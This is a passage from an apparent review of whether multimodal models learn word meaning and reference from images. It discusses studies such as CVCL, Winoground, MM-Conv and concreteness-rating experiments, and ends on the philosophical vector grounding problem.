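Even images without captions can give a model information about language. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on pictures with no captions or labels. They printed words onto photographs and measured how each word changed the model's embedding, compared with a scrambled patch in the same place. In the two largest models, the capital was among the ten candidates nearest to the country, out of 1,560, for 60% of countries. Chance would give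 less than 1%. For synonyms, the rates were only 6% and 10%. The models presumably learned from writing in their training photographs, such as the text on shop signs, maps and packaging. So when images improve a model's knowledge of words, part of the improvement could come from text inside the images.

### Concreteness ratings

Many of these studies sort words by concreteness, which is how directly a word refers to something people can perceive. The scores usually come from Brysbaert and colleagues (2014), who had people rate about 40,000 English words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete) and averaged the ratings for each word. "Nature" scores 2.92, near the middle. Concreteness covers all the senses, so "scream" is concrete although nobody can see a scream, and photographs supply only part of what makes words concrete.

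A related scale, imagery, measures how easily a word arouses a mental image, from 1 to 7. The two scales are strongly correlated.

Psychologists have long found that people process concrete words more easily than abstract ones, and one explanation is that concrete words have a sensory code as well as a verbal one. If images do something similar for a model, its gains should be largest for concrete words. Researchers can also ask a model to rate words itself and compare its ratings with people's. A common measure of the difference is the root mean square error,

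$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's rating of word $i$ and $y_i$ is the human average. A model that rates "nature" at 5 is off by 2.08 on that word. Squaring makes a few large errors count for more than many small ones.

### The same captions with and without pictures

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small language models from scratch on image captions from the web. The datasets ranged from 4,300 captioned images (64,000 words) to 2.1 million (32 million words). For comparison, children hear roughly a million sentences in their first three years. Some models got only the captions. Others also got the images, and learned either by contrastive training, as in CLIP, or by predicting the next word after an image, as in GIT. The image features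 came from a vision model trained on unlabelled images.

The most interesting models were trained on pictures with almost no text around each word. Zhuang and colleagues split every caption into single words and treated each word as a label for the whole picture. A photograph captioned "a dog chasing a ball" would be paired with "dog", then with "chasing", and so on. A model trained this way can learn about "dog" only from the pictures labeled "dog", because the word never appears alongside other words such as "chasing".

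They tested what the models had learned about words in several ways:

- how well the similarity of two words' embeddings matched people's ratings of how related the words are;
- whether a simple classifier could read off features people list for a word, such as that apples are edible or elephants are large;
- whether it could tell synonyms from opposites, kinds and parts;
- whether it could identify a word's part of speech.

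With little data, the contrastive models trained on single words beat the caption-only models on relatedness and features. With the most data, the caption-only models matched or beat them. The caption-only models were better at relations between words and at parts of speech with any amount of data. On parts of speech, the single-word models hardly beat a baseline that had learned only how common each word was. This makes sense, because a photograph of a dog doesn't show that "dog" is a noun.

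The more concrete the words, the closer the single-word contrastive model's relatedness scores came to people's judgments. The caption-only model showed no such trend. The single-word models did badly on verbs, probably because they were trained on still photographs. Their results for colour words were also odd. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that people count "red" and "blue" as related because both are colours, while the models gave too much weight to how different the colours look.

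Contrastive models trained on pictures with full captions did significantly worse than those trained on pictures with single words. GIT, which also had both pictures and full captions, did only slightly better than the caption-only model, and the two models' relatedness scores were almost identical. Giving the models three-word phrases as a compromise didn't solve the problem. Pictures didn't help in a test of whole sentences, where the model should assign a higher probability to "Wear your shoes" than to "Eat your shoes".

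### Starting a language model from pictures

*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) used images to set starting word embeddings in a small language model, instead of the usual random numbers. The idea resembles St Augustine's account in *Confessions* of learning to speak by noticing what his elders pointed at when they named things. Bylinina ran 563,000 labelled image regions through a vision model and averaged the outputs for each word, so "banana" started from the average output for pictures of bananas. The model then trained on about 10 million words of ordinary text. A second model had the same design, text and training settings, but all its embeddings started as random numbers.

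This comparison is about as well matched as possible. The picture-based starting values, or seeds, also contained little hidden linguistic information. One of the three vision models Bylinina tried was a small DINOv3 model. In the smallest DINOv3 model that Gjølbye and colleagues tested, a capital was never among its country's ten nearest words.

On most standard tests, which concern grammar, seeding made no consistent difference. The exception among the tests that needed no further training was COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things. Seeded models gained 1.3 points on COMPS on average, with gains in all nine combinations of vision model and vocabulary size.

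Bylinina then built a larger test of 7,416 items about colour, material, size and shape. In each item, the model should assign a higher probability to a sentence like "A cucumber is green" than to one like "A dune is green". The seeded model was ahead after only a million words of training and finished 2.2 to 2.9 points ahead in three repetitions.

If the pictures caused this gain, it should be larger for the words that had them. Pairs of nouns that both had picture seeds did gain more, about 3 points compared with about 1 for other pairs, but the words with seeds were also more common. When Bylinina reweighted the two groups to have the same mix of common and rare words, the gains were almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.0 points. The comparison is also less clear because the model splits rare words into pieces, and 76% of the nouns counted as unseeded contained a piece that had a seed.

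To separate the effect of pictures from that of frequency, Bylinina generated artificial pictures for 1,155 words that had none. Those words improved no further, but the experiment couldn't really test whether pictures help. Each generated scene contained about six of the target words, and a word typically got all its pictures from one scene. As a result, the new seeds were nearly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.002 for seeds from real pictures.

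The clearest evidence that the pictures mattered comes from the model's embeddings. By the end of training, the seeded embeddings had moved far from their starting points, with a cosine similarity to them of only about 0.15. But the similarities among the words still correlated with the similarities among their pictures at 0.31, compared with 0.10 in the model with random starts. The embeddings therefore kept mostly relational information from the pictures, about which words lay near which others. The pictures were the model's only contact with anything outside text, and in Harnad's terms, they left it with a slightly different dictionary, in which words are still defined by other words.

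### Shapes and colours that a sentence implies

Some of an object's visual features rarely change, such as a cucumber's green color, but others depend on the situation. An eagle's wings are folded in a nest and outstretched in the sky, and readers can picture this even when the text doesn't mention the wings. Jones and colleagues tested whether models pick up such implied details, using sentences and pictures from earlier experiments with people. Their main model was ImageBind, which has CLIP-type text and image encoders.

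When a sentence implied a shape or colour, ImageBind's embedding of the sentence was slightly closer to a picture that matched than to one that didn't. It showed no such effect for orientation or apparent size, or for loudness, which was tested with recordings instead of pictures. Three other CLIP models also showed the shape effect, but only one of them showed the colour effect. The differences were only about 0.01 in cosine similarity.

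A second experiment compared sentences with other sentences. "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" should be closer to "The eagle's wings were outstretched" than to "The eagle's wings were folded". ImageBind showed this effect for shape only. It could match "the nail was horizontal" to a picture of a horizontal nail, but it didn't connect the nail's orientation with whether somebody was hammering it into a wall or a floor. The text-only model GPT-2 showed no effect for any feature.

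Jones and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pictures make text encoders more sensitive to implied features. The support is fairly weak, because the difference between ImageBind and GPT-2 was not itself statistically significant and the models differ in more than their exposure to images. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, while ImageBind's text encoder learned to summarise a whole caption in one embedding, which suits this test much better. The case is slightly stronger because BERT, a text-only model with some training in classifying sentences, also showed no effect.

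### Full-sized models before and after adding images

Qin and colleagues compared seven language models with the vision-language models built from them. They tested knowledge of categories, such as that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. All the questions were text only. For example, a model might read that a scene contains a dog on a yellow surfboard and be asked whether it contains any mammals. The model got credit only if it also correctly answered four similar questions about categories that didn't apply, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

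The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs. Qin and colleagues then checked whether it knew more about the categories. When asked directly, with questions like "Is it true that a cat is an animal?", the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models also arranged the words internally in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 or higher. They conclude that training on images improved the models' use of what they knew about categories and left the knowledge itself nearly unchanged.

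It isn't clear that seeing images explains the advantage. Vision-language models are typically trained to answer questions about scenes, and this training could also help them with scenes described in words. Qin and colleagues showed that most of the models couldn't answer without the description, which rules out memorised answers but not a skill learned from that training. They did find that one vision-language model was more accurate when members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do. The effect was about half as large in its text-only counterpart and not statistically significant. But both estimates are uncertain enough that the two effects might not differ.

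*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, Findings of ACL 2026) compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, a text-only model from Meta, with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built from them. The models answered text-only questions from seven standard sets covering school science, common sense and reading. In the smaller pair, the vision model answered 77.5% correctly and the text-only model 68.0%. In the larger pair, the figures were 85.5% and 78.8%. Roy and colleagues scored each question's concreteness by averaging the concreteness scores of its words, and the vision models' advantage was largest on the most concrete questions.

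This gap may not come from images, although it is what one would hope to find if images taught models about the physical world. Meta (2024) reports adding vision to Llama 3.2 by training extra layers that feed image information into the language model, while leaving the language model's own parameters unchanged. Without a picture in the prompt, those layers have nothing to feed in, so the vision model should answer almost exactly as the text-only model does. A gap of nearly ten points therefore needs another explanation. The released models may differ in some other way, since Qin and colleagues also found an unusual difference between one Llama 3.1 model and its vision counterpart on their simple category questions.

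Some of the gap seems to come from the format of the questions. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about handling everyday objects, the smaller text-only model scored 35.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Leaving PIQA out shrinks the smaller pair's gap from 9.5 points to about 7. PIQA's questions are also likely to be among the more concrete ones, so this failure could exaggerate the trend with concreteness.

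Roy and colleagues also compared the models' embeddings, and report that words of similar concreteness cluster more tightly in the vision models, most visibly for very concrete words. But they measured this mainly on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which distorts distances. In the original embeddings of the smaller pair of models, the average distance between the most concrete words was 0.57 in the text-only model and 0.50 in the vision model, while the distance between the most abstract words fell further, from 0.67 to 0.55. The vision model's words are closer together in general, and the concrete ones are affected least.

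Roy and colleagues also measured how widely each model spreads its attention over the surrounding words. As they predicted, attention tended to be narrower for concrete words, and this tendency was stronger in the vision models. They write in their limitations section that the result replicated in a pair of Qwen models, but in an appendix they report no significant gap for that pair and call it a negative result. The larger vision model's own concreteness ratings were somewhat closer to people's, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7 and the human scale runs from 1 to 5.

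### When the picture has nothing to do with the question

Results from a different pair of Qwen models suggest the opposite. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate about 2,000 words for concreteness and a similar number for imagery. They gave the vision-language models each word alone, with a blank image, with a photograph retrieved for that word, or with one retrieved for another word. The instructions were always to rate the word, not the picture. The table gives the error (RMSE, lower is better) for the text-only Qwen2.5 and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL. The first two columns use the 1-to-5 concreteness scale and the last two the 1-to-7 imagery scale.

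| Model and picture | Abstract words | Concrete words | Low-imagery words | High-imagery words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no picture | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no picture | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, blank image | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, photograph for another word | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, photograph for this word | 1.07 | 0.82 | 2.34 | 1.01 |

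The first two rows compare the models when both get only words. Training on images made the ratings worse overall. On the concreteness scale, the largest loss was for concrete words, where images should have helped most. The ratings improved very slightly for high-imagery words.

Adding a photograph of the word's referent improved the ratings of concrete and high-imagery words but made those of abstract and low-imagery words much worse, largely because it pushed ratings up. This helps when the human rating is high and hurts when it is low, so the model could have improved on concrete words without learning anything about them from the picture. Qwen2.5-VL rated "nature" 3 with a blank image, close to the human rating of 2.92, but 5 with either of two retrieved photographs.

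People handled poor photographs much better than the models did, so the difficulty of illustrating abstract words probably doesn't fully explain the models' errors. When Jiang and colleagues had fifty people rate 500 of the words for imagery, their ratings also rose when a photograph was present, but by only 0.05 points if the photograph had nothing to do with the word. With unrelated photographs, Qwen2.5-VL's ratings rose by 0.44 points and another model's by 1.65. Telling the models in the prompt that the image might be irrelevant reduced some of the errors, mostly for low-imagery words, but the original prompt still worked better for concrete words.

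### Why concrete words and small amounts of data?

Seeing images helps more with concrete words partly because pictures mostly show what those words name. In Bylinina's data, a word's concreteness correlated at 0.46 with whether it labelled any image region. The advantage also depends on the kind of concrete word, since results for verbs are poor, though video might help with those.

One plausible explanation for the effect of data size is that text already contains most of the information needed for the tests. If so, the advantage of pictures should shrink as the amount of text grows, as Zhuang and colleagues found. This would also explain why Qin and colleagues' text-only models, which were trained on far more text, did so well on categories.

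That explanation must be incomplete, though. With the most data, Zhuang and colleagues' single-word contrastive model and caption-only model scored about equally well on relatedness but rated different pairs of words as related, so each had learned something the other hadn't. A model that used both sources well should have beaten either one, but none did.

That suggests the other explanation, that models combine pictures and text poorly. The best evidence is that full captions made contrastive models worse, when they should have done no harm if text merely made the pictures redundant. The likely reason is that contrastive training only requires matching whole captions to whole pictures. When the entire label is "dog", the model has to find the right picture using that word's embedding alone. With "a dog chasing a ball", it can rely largely on the other words.

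Next-word prediction has a different weakness, which is that training does little to make the model use the picture when the preceding text already helps predict the word. Suppose that after "a dog chasing a", a model gives "ball" a probability of 0.5 from the text alone, and the picture raises this to 0.9. The loss falls by $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.6$. If the caption were only the word "ball", the picture might raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.1, and the loss would fall by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. This weakness would explain why GIT's judgments of relatedness were nearly the same as those of a model trained without pictures.

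Bylinina's method avoids this competition because the pictures come before the text. Its advantage lasted to the end of training, which fits the view that the usual ways of combining the two are at fault. But the advantage was only two or three points, even with just 10 million words of text, so text must also supply much of what the test measures. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Large models trained on images from the start would be a better test of how much each matters. In most of Qin and colleagues' pairs, the language model was trained on images only after it had learned its words from text, when reducing the loss required little change to how it represented them. Brown and colleagues trained matched models with images from the start, but tested them on questions about images.

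The tests may also miss some of what models learn from pictures. Words like "the" and "every" appear in image labels, so Bylinina's method gave them seeds too, each an average over many scenes. The seeded model predicted missing function words better in all three repetitions, giving the right word about 8% more probability on average, but none of the grammar tests showed a benefit. It's hard to guess what a model could learn about "the" from a photograph. The seeded models did better on questions about number in six of the nine combinations, which is easier to explain because a photograph of three dogs shows how many there are.

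## Can multimodal models pick out what a word or phrase refers to?

A model might know that cucumbers are green and still fail to find the cucumber in a photograph of a salad. Researchers can test reference directly by giving a model a word or phrase and a scene, and asking it to choose what the words refer to. This comes close to testing what Harnad calls direct grounding. Philosophers disagree about whether passing such a test is enough for a model's words to refer, but both sides can use the results.

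The words used to refer to something may be a single noun, a description such as "the mugs without steam", or an "it" in the middle of a conversation. The less they describe the thing, the more a model has to rely on the scene and on what people said earlier.

### Learning words from one child's recordings

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated how many words a model could learn from what one small child sees and hears. The child wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period, with 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

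Their model, CVCL, learned by contrastive training, as CLIP did, but it matched utterances with video frames from the same moment instead of captions with images. The training data did not indicate which word, if any, in "You want to pour that in the bucket?" named something in view.

The test uses a method from experiments with infants. The model gets one word and four pictures and has to choose the picture that fits the word. One version of the test used frames from the child's own recordings, covering 22 categories. Another used pictures of a single new object on a white background, covering 64 categories. Guessing would give 25% on both.

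| Model | Child's own frames | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL trained with the utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

On the child's own frames, CVCL scored about halfway between chance and perfect, surprisingly close to CLIP, which had far more training data. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that words no longer went with the scenes in which people had said them, the score fell almost to chance. CVCL must therefore have learned to link words to sights from their co-occurrence.

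The model did much worse with new objects. It beat chance on 58 of the 64 words but was right more than half the time on only 16. Some words hardly occur in the recordings, which have 481 examples of "ball" but only three each of "kayak" and "pizza". The child's surroundings also limited what the model could learn. The frames that best matched "stairs" fell into two groups, one of wooden stairs indoors and the other of a blue set outdoors.

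Choosing the right picture for a word is also easier than locating the object within it. Vong and colleagues mapped which parts of a frame contributed most to its match with a word. For "ball" and "car", the maps highlighted the object well, but for "cat" and "paper" they sometimes highlighted something else.

### Does the learner need to share attention?

Many psychologists think children need more than words and sights that occur together. Bender and Koller stress joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know that they do. They cite several studies in support:

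- Baldwin (1995) found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.
- Tomasello and Farrar (1986) found larger vocabularies in toddlers whose caregivers more often named whatever the child was already attending to.
- Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) found that how well babies followed another person's gaze at 10 or 11 months predicted how many words they understood seven or eight months later.
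- Kuhl (2007) found that infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker, but not from television or radio.

CVCL can't follow anyone's gaze or represent that someone is speaking to it, but it still learned to pick out balls and cars. So a learner can connect some words with things without tracking other people's attention, contrary to the strongest version of the claim that word learning requires it.

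But joint attention probably helped produce the data. The camera pointed wherever the child turned to look, and the adults often talked about what the child was doing. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement implicitly support the model's success. The timing of such moments matters. When Trueswell and colleagues (2016) had people watch videos of parents with their children and identify the words the parents had used, shifting the timing by only one or two seconds made people significantly less accurate.

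Training CVCL on the same recordings with every utterance shifted by two seconds would be a good test of how much the model depends on the child's attention. If the score dropped sharply, that would show that the model relies on people naming things at the right moment. Shuffling the utterances doesn't test this, because it also removes the looser connection between words and their general setting, such as between "sand" and an afternoon outdoors.

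CVCL linked the word "hand" to sand. The adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model might have avoided this mistake if someone had held up a hand or pointed to one. Yurovsky (2018) describes evidence that infants learn words from pointing and gaze early in their second year, and that infants and adults also learn by tracking which words and objects occur together. Children may well use both kinds of learning.

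CVCL also had some advantages over a child. It received written transcripts, in which spaces separate the words, and it went through the same recordings many times. But it couldn't reach for anything or ask for a word to be repeated, and it learned from still frames, which probably made verbs harder.

### New words from six pictures

Children can sometimes learn a word from only a few examples. *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether models can do this when it is unclear which thing a word names. Each problem has six computer-generated pictures of simple objects, each labeled with a made-up word or phrase. The model must then choose which of five phrases fits a seventh picture.

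Suppose a picture of a green cylinder is captioned "daxy tufa" and a picture of a magenta cylinder is captioned "hally tufa". From the first picture alone, "tufa" could mean green or cylinder. The second picture rules out green, so "tufa" means cylinder, "daxy" means green and "hally" means magenta.

The best vision-language model, a small version of Flamingo with 1.1 billion parameters, averaged 41.0% across nine kinds of problem. People averaged 73.7%, and guessing would give 20%. In one kind of problem, a rendered hand pointed at an object, and the new word named whatever distinguished that object from the others. Flamingo scored 18.0% on these, about what guessing would give, so it apparently didn't use the pointing. People also did worse here than on average, scoring 54.8%.

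Text-only models did better when they received true captions instead of the pictures. BERT scored 68.3% after training on such problems, and GPT-3.5 scored 63.1% without that training. But the captions mentioned only the features each problem was about, so the models only had to match made-up words with English ones. These models are all small or old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

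### Phrases with the same words

To find what a phrase refers to, a model has to take account of how its words fit together. "The cup on the book" and "the book on the cup" contain the same words but refer to different things. Thrush and colleagues built *Winoground* (2022) from cases like this. The model has to match two pictures to two captions that have the same words in different orders, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". None of the models they tested did much better than chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments with shuffled captions also suggested that models make little use of word order, as one would expect, since contrastive training rarely requires it.

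Chatbots that answer questions about pictures don't have quite the same weakness, because they don't have to reduce a whole picture and a whole caption to one embedding each and compare the two. They can still match a word to the wrong thing in the picture.

Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, tested open-weight multimodal models with transcripts of a two-player game in which a director describes one of three items and a matcher has to choose it. The items are either plain patches of colour or grids of nine coloured squares. The models received the three items side by side in one image, together with the players' typed conversation, and had to answer "left", "middle" or "right".

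The best model, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, chose the right patch 87.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for people. On grids it scored only 66.5%, while people scored 92.7%, so the grids were no harder for people. The language alone doesn't explain the model's trouble with grids. Short conversations made up largely of basic colour words didn't help the models much with patches, and on grids the models often did worse with such conversations than with others.

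One director wrote "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue" about the grid on the left. "Right" describes a position inside the grid, but all eight models that Junker and colleagues list for this example chose the grid on the right. The models tended to repeat whichever position word appeared in the conversation. This resembles the older word-order problem, because "right" affects the answer regardless of what it describes. However, putting three grids into one image may also have made the small squares hard to distinguish.

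### "Orange", "mine" and "it"

Even one colour word can depend on the alternatives. In another round of the game, the word "orange" could describe two of the three patches, although people would more naturally call one of them red. A good listener can settle this by considering what the director would have said about each patch. Suppose a director describing the orange patch would always say "orange", while one describing the redder patch would say "orange" half the time and "red" otherwise. If the two patches are equally likely targets, then

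$$P(\text{orange patch} \mid \text{``orange''}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The largest Qwen model chose the right patch in this round, and all four LLaVA models chose the wrong one. A human matcher could have asked the director a question, but the models had only the finished conversation.

The referent of words such as "mine" and "this one" depends on who is speaking. Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, tested whether models could choose the right words for a given thing, rather than find the thing from the words. Their pictures show a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table, with objects near each of them. If the boy is speaking and the girl is looking at something of his, the right choice is "You prefer mine", not "I prefer mine" or "You prefer yours".

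Most of the seven models were nearly as good as people at choosing plain nouns. With "mine" and "yours", people were right 93% of the time and the best model 85.7%. With "this one" and "that one", people scored 83% and the best model 70.2%. There were four options, so guessing would give 25%.

It's unclear how much this depends on vision. The prompt specified in words who was speaking and who was looking, and included information about ownership or distance. When Dong and colleagues removed the ownership information from the text, every model did much worse with "mine" and "yours". When they removed only the mark showing the target in the picture, accuracy hardly changed. So the models relied mostly on the text. With instructions to reason about who was speaking and who owned what, the three best models came close to human performance on possessives, but not on "this one" and "that one".

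In real conversation, people often use only a pronoun. Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Conv*, recorded 6.7 hours of conversation in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets described simulated apartments to a partner. The speakers produced 4,211 referring expressions, and 49% of them were pronouns such as "it" and "those". The models got the speaker's view at that moment, with or without the preceding conversation, and had to draw a box around the thing referred to. Deichler and colleagues scored each box by its overlap with the true one,

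$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by either box}},$$

and counted 0.5 or more as correct. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by up to a third of its width.

Without the conversation, no model was right on more than 10% of pronouns. With it, Qwen2.5-VL reached 30.4%, the highest score among models that did the whole task at once. The researchers then split the task in two. Qwen2.5-VL first read the conversation without the picture and replaced the pronoun with a description, such as "the wall painting" for "it". Then the same model or another one looked for the described thing in the picture. All the scores in the table are for expressions given with the preceding conversation.

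| Expression | Qwen2.5-VL, one step | Qwen2.5-VL, two steps | Grounding DINO after rewriting | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, such as "the black sofa in the corner" | 53.2% | 54.4% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Partial description, such as "the yellowish one" | 29.6% | 40.8% | 49.5% | 61.0% |
| Pronoun | 30.4% | 50.3% | 56.7% | 55.4% |

Grounding DINO finds objects from short descriptions and can't follow a conversation. After the text was rewritten, it got 56.7% of pronouns right, slightly more than people did. This doesn't show that it matches people, because the tasks differed. People only had to click inside the correct box, which is easier than drawing it. They also had only a still picture and some text to go on, whereas the original listener had been in the conversation.

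Qwen2.5-VL's own improvement from 30.4% to 50.3% is more informative. The model could often work out from the text what "it" meant, and could often find a thing from its description, but it did badly when it had to do both. Deichler and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck isn't the models' ability to find things. That slightly overstates the case, since even Grounding DINO missed 39% of the things when given full descriptions.

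People got 37% of pronouns right without any of the conversation, probably because the speaker's pointing hand was sometimes visible. The models often drew their box around the hand.

### Where current models fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and 58% include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires the model to match colours to particular letters.

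The five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question. If $c$ of the six are correct, the probability that four of them chosen at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer out of six lowers the probability of drawing four correct answers in a row from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the probability of 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%.

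If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues didn't have them repeat the questions or try the variants, so we can't conclude from the 86% that people are more reliable. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models presumably fail less often on everyday questions.

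Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. An AI model assigned the causes, and a second one from a different company attributed almost the same share to perception. The largest groups were errors about a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and counting errors (23%). More reasoning helped little with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

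The newest models are much better at vision than their predecessors, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a consistency score of 21% on the vision questions, compared with 70% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it was one of the models that Kelly and colleagues used to select difficult questions.

### A failure to see, or to know what the word names?

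A model might miscount mugs because it failed to detect one or because it hasn't learned exactly which objects the word "mug" covers. Only the second would be a gap in its referential meaning.

Most of the errors in Kelly and colleagues' test seem to be failures of perception. In 173 of the 303 cases of miscounting, the answer was a near miss, and a model that didn't know what mugs were would be unlikely to get the number of mugs almost right. Of all the failures, 16% involved partly hidden or overlapping objects. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one, whereas a model that didn't know a word should fail whenever the word comes up. This last pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because some variants name different objects. *StateSight*, a 2026 test of spatial reasoning, also found that misperceiving or misreconstructing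 the picture was the most common kind of error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

However, these tests mostly use common words, so they would reveal few gaps in a model's vocabulary. Ordinary scores don't help much either. *HumanSightBench* (2026) points out that they mix perception with language, prior knowledge and reasoning, and that a model can partly answer some questions without the picture.

A better test would vary the word and the picture separately. Suppose a model can't find the thimble among four small objects. The tester could show it a different thimble and, without using the word, ask which of the four is the same kind of thing. The tester could also ask, in text alone, what a thimble is for.

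| Matches one thimble with another | Answers text questions about thimbles | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model can't see what distinguishes a thimble |
| Yes | Yes | It hasn't connected the word with how a thimble looks |
| Yes | No | It hasn't learned the word |

The tester should repeat the test with large, clear pictures and with small, cluttered ones. If the model finds the thimble only in the clear pictures, it can connect the word to the object but has trouble with visual detail or clutter. If it fails with both kinds but can still match one thimble to another, the problem is more likely to be connecting the word to the object.

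Replacing the picture with an accurate caption, as *MEWL* does, can't show whether a model that fails with the picture failed to see the thimble or failed to connect it with the word. The model can choose correctly by matching the word with itself if the caption contains "thimble", and it needs only relational meaning if the caption describes a small metal cap for a fingertip. Success with either caption shows only that the model could do the rest of the task.

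Vong and colleagues also tested their pretrained image encoder directly by training a simple classifier on its visual features, using labelled frames. The classifier was correct 81.6% of the time, 20 points more often than CVCL. Much of the visual information needed for the task was therefore already in the features, but CVCL had not connected it correctly to the words. Its trouble with "hand" probably came from both the features and their connection to the word, since hands look very different from one frame to the next and the adults kept saying "hand" when sand was in view.

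## Do a multimodal model's words refer to the world, or only to pictures?

A multimodal model can find the thimble in a photograph, but it has never been near a thimble. It receives both images and words as numbers, and training has linked some of the numbers for images with those for the word "thimble". The model may therefore have only connected one list of numbers with another, in which case its word refers to pictures at best. Similarly, Harnad's learner with the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would gain little from illustrations if they also came as strings of characters.

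A model that receives only pictures of objects may still be able to refer to the objects. When a person sees and touches a thimble, the brain too receives only nerve impulses from the eyes and fingertips. If intermediate steps ruled out reference, people couldn't refer to anything. Some chains of steps between object and word must be enough for reference, and the dispute is about which ones.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a detailed answer in the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether a model's internal states have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. This is a separate question from whether the model understands anything, since some cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them.

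### Why a link to a picture isn't enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept only one of the five kinds of grounding, the referential kind, as an answer, because the others connect representations with other representations. A word linked to a picture of a dog could also be linked to dogs because the picture resembles them, but then the resemblance would provide the connection to the world, and the link between word and picture would only extend it to the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. A text-only model could learn such a word as fully as anyone.

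The paper draws on decades of philosophy for two requirements an internal state must meet to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. The system must also use the information, as an animal uses its edge-detecting cells to find food. Without the second requirement, a puddle would represent rain, because every effect carries information about its cause.

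Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can test whether a neural network contains a piece of information and whether it uses that information. If a simple classifier can tell from the network's internal state whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the network contains that information. If researchers then erase the information and the network's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the network was using it.

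The other requirement is that the state can be wrong. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the cell represented whatever makes it fire, it would represent flies-or-bees, and the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. A mistake is possible only if the cell has a function, something it is supposed to respond to. On the most widely held account, functions come from history. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Learning can also produce functions, within a single lifetime.

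Putting these together, a state $R$ represents $X$ when

- $R$ carries information about $X$, and the system uses $R$ because it does;
- selection or learning favoured $R$ because it carried this information.

$R$ misrepresents when it occurs without $X$.

Text-only models can meet the requirement about information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they have heard or read about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of communication. It is harder to show that a model has the right history.

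### Learning what counts as a mistake

During pretraining, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the next token in the text. If a web page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training penalizes the model for predicting "Canberra". This standard concerns only text, so it seems that no state of the model acquires the function of tracking cities.

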